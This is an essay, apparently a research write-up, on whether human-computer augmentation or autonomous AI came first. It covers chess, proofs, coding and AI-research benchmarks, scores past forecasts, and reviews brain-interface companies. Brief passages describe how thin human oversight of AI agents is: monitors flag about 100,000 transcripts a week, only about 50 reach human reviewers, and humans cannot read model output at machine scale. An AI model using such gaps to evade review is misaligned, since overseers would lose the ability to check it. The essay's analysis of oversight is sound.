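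After seeing Claude's proof, she tested how much those notes would help other models. She gave them to two publicly available models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, along with the 1982 paper and a paper containing some related conjectures, and told the models to combine the approach in the notes with an identity from the 1982 paper. Each refuted the related conjectures in under half an hour. After a second prompt, each found an algorithm that, by known results, refutes the 3SUM conjecture. Without the notes, neither model could refute the related conjectures in three attempts.

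On this one problem, the public models needed a mathematician's idea to succeed, while one company's stronger internal model did not. The test was small, with one successful run per model. Vassilevska Williams also chose the 1982 paper knowing that it contained the answer, but this doesn't explain the difference the notes made, because the models had that paper in the failed attempts too.

The second result left even less for people to do. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing yes or no for each of *n* variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Faster methods were known, but each added variable still multiplied their running time by a fixed factor, and according to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no method could avoid this. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with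 an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that of any such method. An internal Claude model discovered the algorithm, which can also count the solutions. A computer has checked the proof in Lean, but the website that hosts the paper labels it as mainly AI-generated text, with human understanding of "some parts".

Mathematicians could have contributed to the 3-SAT paper what Alman and Vassilevska Williams contributed to theirs, and perhaps some will. But nobody needed to understand the whole proof before the result was established. People now contribute almost nothing to such a result if the aim of mathematics is to know which statements are true, though almost all the work remains if the aim is for people to understand why they are true.

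These successes also give a biased picture, because laboratories announce the problems that a model solved alone but seldom those it failed to solve and might have solved with a mathematician's suggestion. For some hard problems, a mathematician working with a model no longer has an advantage over the model alone in finding a proof, but nobody outside the laboratories knows what share of hard problems this is true for.

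The start of the interim is even less certain in mathematics than in chess. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check well over a thousand cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. The interim lasted about 50 years if it began then, but only about five if it began around 2021, when AI systems started to suggest conjectures that mathematicians could then prove, which is the kind of help Gowers had in mind.

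### Programming: set tests and open goals

On programming tasks with a clear test, AI systems can now beat expert work without a person's help. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5, given up to 12 hours to improve working scientific programs, beat the experts' versions on 86 of 100 when hidden tests scored them. Because the programs already worked, the agents did not have to decide what the software should be for. Nobody seems to have tested whether an expert working with Opus 5.5 would have done better still.

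When the goal is more open-ended, people still seem to matter. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic examined, users made most of the planning decisions, and those who knew the task succeeded more often than novices. But the study compared users only with one another, so it can't show whether the experienced users improved on what the agent would have done alone.

Writing code is also only part of producing useful software. If it takes up 40% of the time on a project, a machine that wrote the code instantly would make the whole project only 1.67 times as fast, by the same arithmetic that limited Licklider's gains to a factor of 6.7. The remaining time would go on deciding what to build, reviewing it and getting other people to agree.

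The tasks people still do prolong the team's advantage only if people improve the result by doing them. A developer who notices that a feature would confuse customers does improve it, but one who approves changes because the firm requires a signature may only delay it.

### AI research: designing experiments and choosing questions

AI companies have tried to measure how much of their own research AI now does. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which grades work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic applied the scale by drawing about 15,000 research and development tasks from internal records and messages and sorting them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how people and AI divided each kind of work, and a separate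 Claude model assigned the grade.

In August Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. By these figures, most of the research was still in the interim, with people and AI sharing the steps.

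Supervision can mean very little human attention, though. IT之家 also reports that automatic monitoring flagged about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further checks, and that only the 50 or so highest-priority ones went to human reviewers. These checks were for dangerous behaviour, not research quality, and the engineers who assign the work presumably look at much more of it. Even so, the category "AI leads" could include both close supervision and almost none.

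Since Claude did the grading, an outside check would be valuable. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic when it prepared its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

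*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI with people directly. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing data for training a language model, and recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task. The expert or the model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent wrote the code in every attempt. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one powerful chip. A model's score was the computing time the best expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the computing time the model needed.

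Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it could match in about 17 hours what the best expert achieved in 40. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025 the leading models' score had doubled about every three months, but the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, had doubled only every 14.6 months.

The experts had AI to write their code but could not use it to design experiments. TasteVal therefore shows that a machine has overtaken people at this task, but not that people can no longer help it. Jaffe and Sherburn noticed that the best human attempts began by measuring how much results varied by chance and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation, so an expert might still have improved its work. Neither people nor models invented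 a new method in the submissions the researchers classified, so the tasks may not have left much room for originality.

The models also did worse when the goal was vague. In four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and told the models only that a score existed. Scores fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0, an earlier model, and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, both drops could be due to chance. The comparison with the experts is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see the rule while they worked.

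Two other tests suggest that people keep an advantage in choosing what to study, which TasteVal did not measure. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and compared their answers with experienced researchers' preferences. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The paper estimated that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models could design better studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

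The TASTE result is hard to interpret because its correct answers are the ones researchers preferred, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. Nobody will know which proposals were really better until someone carries them out, and perhaps not for years after that.

### Why some interims are shorter

The table gives rough dates for each field. The second column asks only whether people got better results with the machine's help.

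| Task | Machine becomes a useful partner | Machine beats the best people working without it | People stop improving the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing chess | 1993–1998 | 1997 | 2007, 2014 or later |
| Finding proofs | 1976 or about 2021 | 2026, on some hard problems | 2026, on some hard problems |
| Writing code to pass set tests | About 2021 | By 2026 | Not tested |
| Producing useful software | About 2021 | Not shown | Probably not yet |
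| Designing AI experiments | No clear date | 2026 | Not tested |
| Choosing research questions | No clear date | Not yet | Not yet |

A team's advantage seems to end sooner when there is a clear test of success. A chess game has a definite result and Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, so developers can train a machine on its own attempts without asking a person to judge them. When a computer can apply the test, the team also no longer needs a person to tell good answers from bad ones. Work on the override model showed how much a team otherwise depends on that skill.

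A person's feeling for what is worth trying also matters less when a machine can make so many attempts. An engine can play thousands of games against itself overnight, and a model can try and abandon a thousand failed proofs using only computing time. Vassilevska Williams and Akmal, by contrast, tried their approach on a few identities, then put their notes aside and went on to other work.

How long a team's advantage lasts also depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose an expert can still help a model until it is ten times as efficient as the expert, a threshold invented for this example. Going from equal to ten times as efficient takes 3.3 doublings. At TasteVal's earlier pace of one doubling every 14 months, the expert would stay useful for nearly four years after the model drew level. At the pace since December 2025, that period would be ten months. Faster progress may partly explain why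 proof-finding has no obvious counterpart to the years after 1997 when chess players remained useful.

Unclear goals prolong a human-machine team's advantage. Nobody can write a test for whether software is worth having or a question is worth asking, and whether a result is good depends partly on the people who will use it. A machine might learn to predict what they want, but it would have to learn from their reactions, which arrive slowly.

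Responsibility also keeps people involved. Alman and Vassilevska Williams took full responsibility for a paper whose central idea came from a machine, and a hospital or a court will usually want a person to answer for a decision. This can keep people and machines working together even after the people can only sign off the work, not improve it.

Physical work lengthens both, because trials are slow, as they were for brain implants, and a machine gets few chances to learn from its mistakes. Someone also has to handle the samples and operate on the patients. Much of that contribution is manual, and a scientist who carried out a machine's experiments without changing them would be closer to Licklider's "humanly extended machine" than to his symbiosis.

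### Three fields are a weak base

Chess is the only one of the three fields in which the team's advantage has probably ended, and how long it lasted is uncertain by more than a factor of two. Mathematics and programming are not independent cases, because the same companies' models do both, and both benefit from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. If progress in such training stalled, the team's advantage would last longer in both fields.

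Researchers also know most about these fields for the same reasons machines advanced in them. Games, proofs and programs leave complete digital records and are easy to score. Work in nursing, diplomacy and management is harder to record and score, so these fields lack good measurements and, so far, machines that clearly do as well alone as in a team with people.

Averaging only the fields that have finished would make the error worse. Suppose ten fields begin their interims on the same day, and the interims last 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 years. After 15 years, three have ended, with an average length of 10 years, but the average for all ten is 27.5 years. Using chess and proof-finding to predict how long lawyers or surgeons will keep improving a machine's work would mean relying on the fields that finished first.

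## Which forecasts were errors and which were reasonable bets

A forecast can fail even though its author reasoned well. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) discusses two relevant cases. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop knew more about AI than almost anyone, so their expectations would have seemed the most reliable available, but they turned out to be very wrong. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, argued that computers would struggle with ambiguity and that progress would stall. He was largely right about the years that followed, though readers at the time had good reasons to trust the experts instead.

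People who expected IA to come first may therefore have been wrong but still reasonable. Forecasts with dates are the easiest to check, and others have already scored some of them.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil made long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. Armstrong and colleagues split the 2009 list into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers, who each assessed them in a random order. The volunteers counted a statement as true if it had happened by 2011. One volunteer supplied nearly a third of the 531 judgements, but giving each volunteer equal weight changed the results by only about a percentage point.

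Later, 34 volunteers judged 105 statements about 2019 in much the same way. Kurzweil did considerably worse at the longer range.

| Judgement | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Could not decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 50% |

Kurzweil judged 102 of 108 predictions correct in one review of his own record and 127 of 147, or 86%, in another. *Futurist predictions* checked a list of his predictions that an admirer had cited to support the 86% figure, and scored the list at 7%.

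Much of this disagreement comes from how people count. Suppose a forecaster gets 60% of individual claims right but puts three unrelated claims into each prediction. Scoring each claim separately gives 60%, while requiring all three to be right gives about 22% (0.6³). Splitting predictions can also inflate a forecaster's score. A volunteer who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil* had marked a prediction that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel as false, but then had to mark the next statement, that local roads would still be mostly conventional, as true.

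Neither group of volunteers scored human-computer integration separately from progress in machines. However, the 2019 volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they judged false, and all five were about connecting people's senses more closely to computers. These statements predicted, among other things, phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eyes, and an artificial sense of touch convincing enough for medical examinations and sex.

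Another reader of *Assessing Kurzweil*, who had graded some of the predictions, thought Kurzweil's software predictions had held up much better than those about hardware and biology. Live captions, speech recognition, translation apps and the wide use of neural networks arrived roughly on time, but carbon nanotube chips did not. The successes include tools for people as well as more capable machines, so they don't show that Kurzweil was right about AI and wrong about IA. He seems to have done worst on technology that people had to wear or that had to fool their senses, though this is based on a handful of statements and one reader's impression.

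Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is a better test of which would come first. He expected machines at least close to human intelligence and implants that improved memory and reasoning. By December 2026, with three years left, the machines had largely arrived, but companies were still testing the implants only on patients.

### What the Extropians expected by 2026

In 1995 seven Extropians, including the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, estimated when advances such as indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that consume asteroids would arrive. *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (Tabarrok, 2023) introduced a retrospective on their estimates. A commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI* reports that Drexler came last of the seven. He had expected that by 2026 people would have built complete molecular assemblers, revived frozen patients, uploaded minds and moved a substantial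 part of the economy outside the solar system, none of which has happened.

Drexler's defender in the discussion replied that if all the predictions came true in the next 30 years, Drexler would have been wrong only by a factor of two. The critic was confident that no more than one would come true by then. An error of a factor of two can make a forecast wrong about which technology comes first. Doubling Drexler's 31 years moves uploading from 2026 to 2057, which leaves plenty of time for something else to arrive before it.

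The ranking is weak evidence of anyone's skill, because the seven shared many ideas and, when nothing on a list has happened, whoever gave the latest dates ranks highest regardless of their reasoning. Of Drexler's four failed predictions, only uploading bears on whether amplified humans or autonomous AI would come first. His one notable success was his 1986 prediction that a worldwide hypertext system would be available within a decade. Like Kurzweil, he did well on tools for handling information and badly on changes to bodies and matter. One possible reason, suggested in a comment on *Futurism's Track Record*, is that incremental changes to existing technologies are generally easier to predict than qualitative shifts.

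Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast dates have the same problem with nanotechnology, which he expected before transhuman AI or uploading. In a post that June, he argued that the first upload would quickly lead to superhuman intelligence because its makers could run it faster. He seems to have been right to put AI ahead of uploading, but he was wrong to put nanotechnology ahead of AI.

### What a forecaster could have known in 1960

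A well-informed person in 1960 would have heard that thinking machines were coming soon. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their original sources, places the peak of AI optimism between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which means between about 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he had moved his estimate for an ultraintelligent machine to 1994, give or take ten years.

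Some accounts overstate how optimistic early AI researchers were. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser found clear errors elsewhere in the article. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within 20 years, but in the same passage he said people would keep an economic advantage in some jobs, including certain kinds of problem-solving.

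Anyone who trusted these experts should still have expected tools to come before thinking machines, because useful computers already existed. But the lead would have been short. Licklider's guess that people would use the partnership for 15 years was therefore close to expert opinion, and he allowed for the experts being wrong by adding that it might be 500. By 1980 events had disproved Simon's forecast but not Licklider's.

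Some doubts were also reasonable. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, remarked that computers were bad at pattern recognition, judgement and insight. As Muehlhauser recounts, Shannon suspected that such problems needed a different type of computer, in which groups of components would share a function and no single part would have an easily described job. That fairly describes a modern neural network. Someone who shared Shannon's doubts could expect people to stay in charge for a long time without expecting an augmented person to be the first to go beyond the human range of intelligence.

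Nobody in 1960 had evidence that direct enhancement would work, and RAND's panels soon expected it well after the high-IQ machine. The 1960 case for intelligence amplification was about tools, and it was a sound forecast of what would help people first, and for some time.

### What a forecaster could have known in 1993

By 1993 AI had a long record of disappointment. The US government cancelled its funding for machine translation after a 1966 report found no prospect of a useful system for scientific text. Money for neural-network research nearly disappeared after Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that simple networks had severe limits. In the 1970s the British government ended its support for AI at all but two universities. Companies then invested heavily in "expert systems", which applied specialists' rules to narrow problems, and by 1988 the industry was worth billions of dollars.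 The "AI winter" that senior researchers had warned of in 1984 then followed.

Meanwhile, personal computers had spread through offices and homes, and the Internet was growing fast. Computer hardware might not match the brain for another ten to forty years. A forecaster could reasonably have said that people using computers had kept improving for three decades, while machines that could think for themselves had repeatedly failed to appear.

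This takes the outside view, predicting how something will turn out from the record of similar things. *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* quotes a passage reporting the view of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Dan Lovallo that this usually gives more realistic estimates than imagining how events will unfold. The difficulty is choosing what counts as similar. In 1993, computer tools had an excellent record, whereas no brain implant, drug or genetic change had ever raised a healthy person's intellect far above its natural level. The record of tools supports a forecast of better workstations, but a forecast of superhuman people also needed support from the record of direct enhancement, unless tools alone could produce them.

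AI's failures were also weaker evidence than they seemed. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about useful, narrow programs, so its collapse was weak evidence about human-level AI. Most of the failures also happened on computers far less powerful than a brain. Even by the optimistic estimate at the 1992 workshop, the largest machines might have had only a thousandth of the brain's power. Researchers would probably have failed on such machines whether their ideas were good or bad. Vinge thought it was probably foolish to expect human-level machines before the hardware was ready, and that critics of machine intelligence would get good press until then.

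Moravec knew the same history and still expected machines to succeed. In *The Age of Robots*, written in 1993, he judged that AI programs had dealt with only about a millionth of the problem. But he expected hardware to match even the best-developed parts of human intelligence in less than fifty years, and thought robotics offered the fastest way to the software. He expected slow progress from copying the nervous system, partly because examining a working brain in detail is so tedious, a difficulty that also faced anyone who hoped to improve brains.

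A forecaster in 1993 should have been very confident that tools would keep helping people before machines could replace them. The evidence supported roughly even odds, or slightly worse, that augmented people would surpass the best humans across most intellectual work before machines did. AI's record was a good reason to expect superhuman machines to take a long time. But augmented people could come first only if someone found a way to make them superhuman in the meantime, and nobody had yet found one.

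### Who made which mistake

Critics could accuse the IA forecasters of at least five mistakes. No one made all of them, and Licklider made none.

| Proposed mistake | Who made it | Who avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| Treating tools and direct enhancement as one trend | Vinge, in part | Licklider, Engelbart, RAND's panels, Hanson |
| Comparing teams only with unaided people | Engelbart; Vinge, in one remark | Licklider, Brooks |
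| Assuming people must understand intelligence to build it | Vinge, loosely; Hanson, as a stated assumption | Licklider, Bostrom |
| Overlooking how fast each side improves | Vinge and Brooks, in part | Licklider, Moravec, Yudkowsky |
| Letting a wish for human control shape the forecast | Possibly More | Den Otter |

It is unclear whether Vinge made the first mistake. He grouped tools and implants together, which made IA as a whole look as promising as its most successful part. But he openly acknowledged how difficult implants would be, and most of the projects he recommended were tools. Hanson distinguished between the two and expected tools to arrive well before direct enhancement.

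Engelbart's fictional researcher compared people who used computers with people who had none, but never with a computer working alone. That was a natural comparison for someone proposing better tools, and Engelbart made no claim about which would come first. Vinge's remark about a PhD with a good workstation has the same weakness, but he did make a claim about the route to superhuman intelligence. Brooks correctly compared the human-machine team with the machine alone, but wrongly assumed that the person would always add something.

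The belief that builders would have to understand intelligence before they could create it turned out to be false, but people held it in different ways. Hanson presented it as the condition for his scenario, so events have not really tested what he said would follow from it. Some contemporaries doubted the belief, including Bostrom and the speech researchers whose optimism Licklider had reported.

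Overlooking the speed of improvement was probably the worst mistake, because forecasters could have avoided it without knowing anything about later AI. Vinge counted on steady progress in hardware but did not consider that genetics allowed at most one round of improvement to the brain by 2030. Brooks was right that a human-machine team can use every advance in AI, but those advances improve only the machine. Yudkowsky did consider speed when he mentioned how long enhanced children would take to grow up.

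Kurzweil made the opposite mistake and expected human bodies to improve almost as fast as computers. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and would be rising by more than a year annually within ten years. *Futurist predictions* puts the actual rate at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil was giving 2029 as the date for unlimited life expectancy, 18 years later than his 2001 forecast implied.

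Wishful thinking is much harder to prove. According to Kevin Kelly's blog, The Technium, the computer scientist Pattie Maes noticed that colleagues who hoped to escape death by downloading their minds tended to predict that the Singularity would come just before they would otherwise die. If this were a general pattern, younger people would predict later dates, but someone who looked at a sample of forecasts found that they did not systematically do so.

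Among the IA forecasters, den Otter most clearly separated what he wanted from what he expected. He badly wanted people to come first but still expected AI to win. Yudkowsky made the same separation. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, called intelligence-enhancement technologies "far more powerful" than the material abundance people hoped for from nanotechnology, and he still favoured enhancement in 1999, when he predicted that AI would come first. Vinge had hoped to find that IA was safer, but admitted that he had not. By contrast, More both preferred and predicted an integration of people and machines, without giving a reason for the order. That is grounds for suspecting that his preference shaped his prediction, although a person can also have good reasons to expect what they want.

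### The case that IA won

One could argue that there was no misjudgement. People began working interactively with computers in the 1960s, and machines started settling major open problems with little direction only in the mid-2020s. Amplification through tools therefore came first, by about sixty years. That is four times Licklider's central guess of 15 years, but well within his range of 10 to 500.

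People whose abilities were amplified by computers also built the AI that followed. Engineers use software to design the chips AI runs on, because they can't lay out billions of transistors by hand. Programmers wrote the training software with screens, editors and shared files much like those Engelbart demonstrated in 1968. The training text was gathered through the Internet. Engelbart's own group never gained a large lead, but across the economy people did use better computers to make better computers, until the computers could do much of the work themselves. On this view, IA led to AI, and people who present the two as rivals have misunderstood what happened.

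This is a strong defence of Licklider, who forecast an interim period before machines worked alone. It is a much weaker defence of anyone who expected augmented people to reach superhuman ability first. Since the 1960s, people have used computers to develop nearly every advanced technology. If Simon had been right and thinking machines had arrived in 1980, amplified people would have built those too. The argument would therefore put IA first whenever AI arrived, so it can't show whether anyone predicted the order correctly.

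People can also help build a machine without matching its abilities. The engineers who designed chess programs did not become the best players in the world, and Vinge was comparing ways of creating a greater-than-human mind.

### A verdict for each sense of "first"

IA became widely useful several decades before autonomous AI, as forecast. Those forecasts were also fairly safe, since people in 1960 were already using computers for calculations that would have taken them months by hand. IA's lead came entirely from tools. Direct enhancement has helped some patients a great deal but has given healthy people little more than the small effects of stimulants.

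IA has often led first in a particular task, but not reliably. In chess, teams of people and engines were better than engines alone for between nine and 21 years. In other tasks there may have been no such period. In the trials on fake hotel reviews and written diagnostic cases, the machine scored higher alone than with a person, and nobody had shown that teams using earlier machines did better than those machines alone. Brooks's claim that the team wins at every level of technology was therefore an error, though a reasonable description of the chemistry problems he knew best.

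No augmented person has surpassed the best humans across most intellectual work. Autonomous AI has not clearly done so either, since people still seem better at choosing research questions and at some work with vague goals. But AI has surpassed the best specialists on a growing range of hard problems, and direct enhancement has no comparable achievement. Anyone who expected augmented people to surpass the best humans first was almost certainly wrong. Vinge's claim that IA was the easier route to superhuman intelligence was a reasonable bet about the early stages, but a poor one about getting all the way there. It is still harder to refute than the forecast about which would come first, because AI received far more money and talent.

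Human-machine teams were also the first to produce most new knowledge, if we count scientists who rely on computers for calculations, data and simulations. They probably still produce most of it, since even Anthropic found in August 2026 that Claude did none of its research fully autonomously. Licklider was right that these teams would come first. He also forecast that machines would later make the main advances alone, which has begun to happen in mathematics but not yet in most other fields.

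### How much one outcome can teach

These judgements are easier to make in 2026 than they were in 1960 or 1993. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was once we know what happened. One of Kurzweil's volunteers thought China's rise as an economic power had been obvious. Another reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* replied that China could have stalled as Japan did, and that Japan's continued rise had once seemed obvious too.

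Muehlhauser faced the same difficulty with Dreyfus. He found the 1965 critique of AI impressive and guessed that it would have persuaded him at the time, but he acknowledged that he could never read it without knowing what happened over the next 50 years. Looking at what other people concluded from the same evidence partly helps. Moravec and RAND's panels expected intelligent machines before enhanced brains, so it was possible to get the order right. But picking out the successful forecasters afterwards and assuming that everyone should have listened to them is still misleading, because people in 1965 would have had to know to believe Dreyfus over nearly the whole field.

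Armstrong and colleagues also suggest asking whether the result would have been the same if history had gone slightly differently. If video games had never created a large market for graphics chips, which AI developers later used for training, AI might have arrived years later. If regulators had approved implants more freely, each round of improvement would still have taken years. It therefore seems that fairly small changes could have made the interim much longer or shorter, but that only a large one could have put superhuman people ahead of superhuman machines.

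A single outcome, even a robust one, is limited evidence about which forecaster had the better model. Suppose two forecasters in 1993 seemed equally trustworthy, but one gave augmented people a 70% chance of reaching superhuman ability before machines, and the other gave them 30%. If machines then got there first, the second forecaster had given that result a 70% chance and the first only 30%. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence, the probability that the second had the better model would rise from 50% to 70%. That would leave a 30% chance that the first had the better model and was unlucky.

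Scoring many forecasts from the same people can reveal more than scoring one. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they called "very likely" by the year 2000, and an expert panel later judged how many had happened. Open Philanthropy finds it plausible that the forecasts did poorly, and hard to believe that Kahn and Wiener really expected 90–95% of such radical predictions to come true. Vinge also wrote "very likely", but about a single comparison, so we can't tell from his record how much confidence he meant by it.

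## Judging present forecasts of human-AI integration

Nobody can score today's forecasts about people and AI yet, but the mistakes in the older ones suggest what to ask about them:

- Which kind of integration does the forecaster mean? Vinge's case looked stronger than it was because he put tools and implants under one name.
- Does the forecaster compare the human-machine team with the machine alone? A team that beats an unaided person shows only that the machine is useful.
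- Which step improves most slowly? Better electrodes help little if each trial takes years.
- As the machine improves, does the person contribute more or less?
- Would the forecaster believe it if it were unwelcome?
- What observation, by what date, would settle it?

A forecast that does badly on these questions can still come true. The questions test how well supported the forecast is and whether anyone will be able to tell if it fails.

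The easiest way to apply the question about unwelcome conclusions is to keep the evidence and reverse the conclusion. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that it is hard to imagine people keeping their "collective grasp on the world" without new breakthroughs, and predicts that one of these will be "the accelerated fusion of man and machine". But a pessimist could agree that people need such a breakthrough and conclude that they will lose their grasp, so the need is equally consistent with both predictions and supports neither.

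### Kurzweil's merger

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still expects AI to pass a demanding Turing test by 2029, which means judges couldn't tell it from a person in a text conversation. He writes that in the 2030s people will connect "the upper ranges of our neocortices to the cloud". The neocortex is the outer layer of the brain, which does much of our reasoning. He expects this connection to have extended people's minds "many millions-fold" by 2045.

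He means direct enhancement, which he expects to come after AI, as he did in 1999. He says engineers will build the interfaces "aided by superhuman AI".

He has also kept to his date. In an interview with Fortune (2013), he predicted that in the 2030s computerised devices the size of blood cells would enter the brain through the bloodstream and link it to the cloud. Keeping the date fixed makes his forecast easier to check, because a forecast that is postponed every few years can never be proved wrong.

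The technology has a long way to go in the time left. In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a four-year-old company that wants to send charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose. Magnetic coils in a cap would use the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity. The company was still experimenting on mice, and the cap it showed was a non-working mock-up (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). Neuralink needed about eight years from its founding to its first patient and ten to its pivotal trial. At that pace, Subsense would reach its first patient around 2030 and a pivotal trial around 2032. It could then have a medical device on sale before 2040, but adding layers to a healthy person's neocortex would require far more than reading some signals from a patient's brain.

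Kurzweil expects superhuman AI to speed this up. It could improve the design of the particles and the software, but it would do much less to shorten the time doctors must watch a patient to learn whether the particles do harm. A reviewer in Nautilus objected that Kurzweil seems to think technology advances in a straight line, although its history is full of dead ends. His favourite trend, the growth in computing power per dollar, has been remarkably steady. But that trend is about computers, and his predictions have done worst on devices that people wear or put inside themselves.

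Even if the link between brain and machine works, it is unclear what the person would add. Kurzweil expects the artificial part of a linked mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and concludes that AI will extend people rather than compete with them. At a thousand to one, the brain would supply about 0.1% of the total capacity. A small share can matter a great deal, as when a client tells an architect what to build. But the linked person would outdo the same machine running alone only if the brain contributed something the machine lacks, and capacity figures can't show whether it does.

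### What Neuralink and Merge Labs have promised

Musk has described Neuralink's purpose more often than he has predicted its success. Testifying in April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI, he said Neuralink's goal was "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis" (Fortune, 2026). If people achieved that symbiosis, he added, "we can achieve an AI that is better for humanity" (quoted in Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony*). In an earlier remark quoted by Teslarati, he said a fast brain interface "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem", meaning how to keep powerful AI under control and how to keep people useful. He didn't say in any of these statements when he expected Neuralink to succeed.

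The control problem shows why the link may not be the slowest step. The Claude model that found the route to a faster 3SUM algorithm produced 16 million tokens in one session, or 64 million bits at four characters a token and one bit a character. A person reading at 45 bits per second, near the top of the measured range, would need more than 16 days without sleep to read it all, and a faster link would hardly help. If AI systems produce more each year and people read no faster, the share of the work that a person can check will keep falling.

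Merge Labs is a newer company with a similar aim. It has raised $252 million from OpenAI and other investors, and its six founders include Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* (2026) describes its plan to use ultrasound. Electrodes pick up only nearby neurons, whereas ultrasound can reach several centimetres into the brain and show details about a tenth of a millimetre across. A cube of cortex that size holds a few dozen neurons, so ultrasound alone would blur their signals together. The founders therefore want to give neurons proteins that change how the cells respond to ultrasound when active. Delivering them would presumably take gene therapy, and no existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain.

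One of the founders, Alex Blania, acknowledged to Core Memory that "there's still a lot of scientific risk" and that the work would probably take many years. He is pursuing it because he thinks a device to help people use AI is "equally important as AGI itself" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human breadth), since it would make the technology meaningful to people. His argument is a reason to want the device, but it isn't evidence that the device will work.

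Another founder, Sumner Norman, argued that "restoration and augmentation live on a continuum", because the technologies that restore lost functions will eventually create new ones. This is plausible for hardware, since an interface that reads more neurons would help both a paralysed patient and a healthy customer. But engineers who restore speech can measure success by comparing the interface's output with the words the patient meant to say, while nobody knows what pattern of neural activity would make a good mathematician better.

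OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) adds that AI will speed up Merge Labs' research and interpret its users' intentions. Merge Labs, like Kurzweil, is therefore counting on better AI to make human-AI integration possible.

Altman's forecasts are loose. In a 2017 blog post quoted by The Debrief, he reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley for the year humans and machines would merge fell between 2025 and 2075. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he suggested that by 2035 "maybe" a breakthrough in materials science one year would lead to high-bandwidth brain interfaces the next, and that some people would "plug in". He also wrote that "the merge happens slowly". If it happens slowly and has no agreed starting point, no one will ever be able to show that it failed to happen by a given year.

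Some people who hope for a merger with AI are already acting on that hope. Olson (2026), in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*, reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to delay having children until implants can augment their intelligence. This suggests he is sincere, but it isn't evidence of when such implants will exist. Investors' funding isn't evidence of that either, because venture capitalists expect most of their investments to fail.

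### One forecast in numbers

A forecast can sound plausible because each of its parts does. One example is the claim that by 2040 healthy people with implants will outperform the best AI at research. Suppose, generously, that these people are also allowed to use AI, so they only have to outperform the AI working alone. Four things must happen for the claim to come true. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and each assumes that the steps above it have happened.

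| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons are implanting healthy people by 2035 | 60% | 60% |
| The implants improve reasoning or memory, and not just control of a computer | 20% | 12% |
| The improvement is large enough to make people much better researchers by 2040 | 30% | 3.6% |
| Those researchers, using AI, do better than the best AI alone | 10% | 0.36% |

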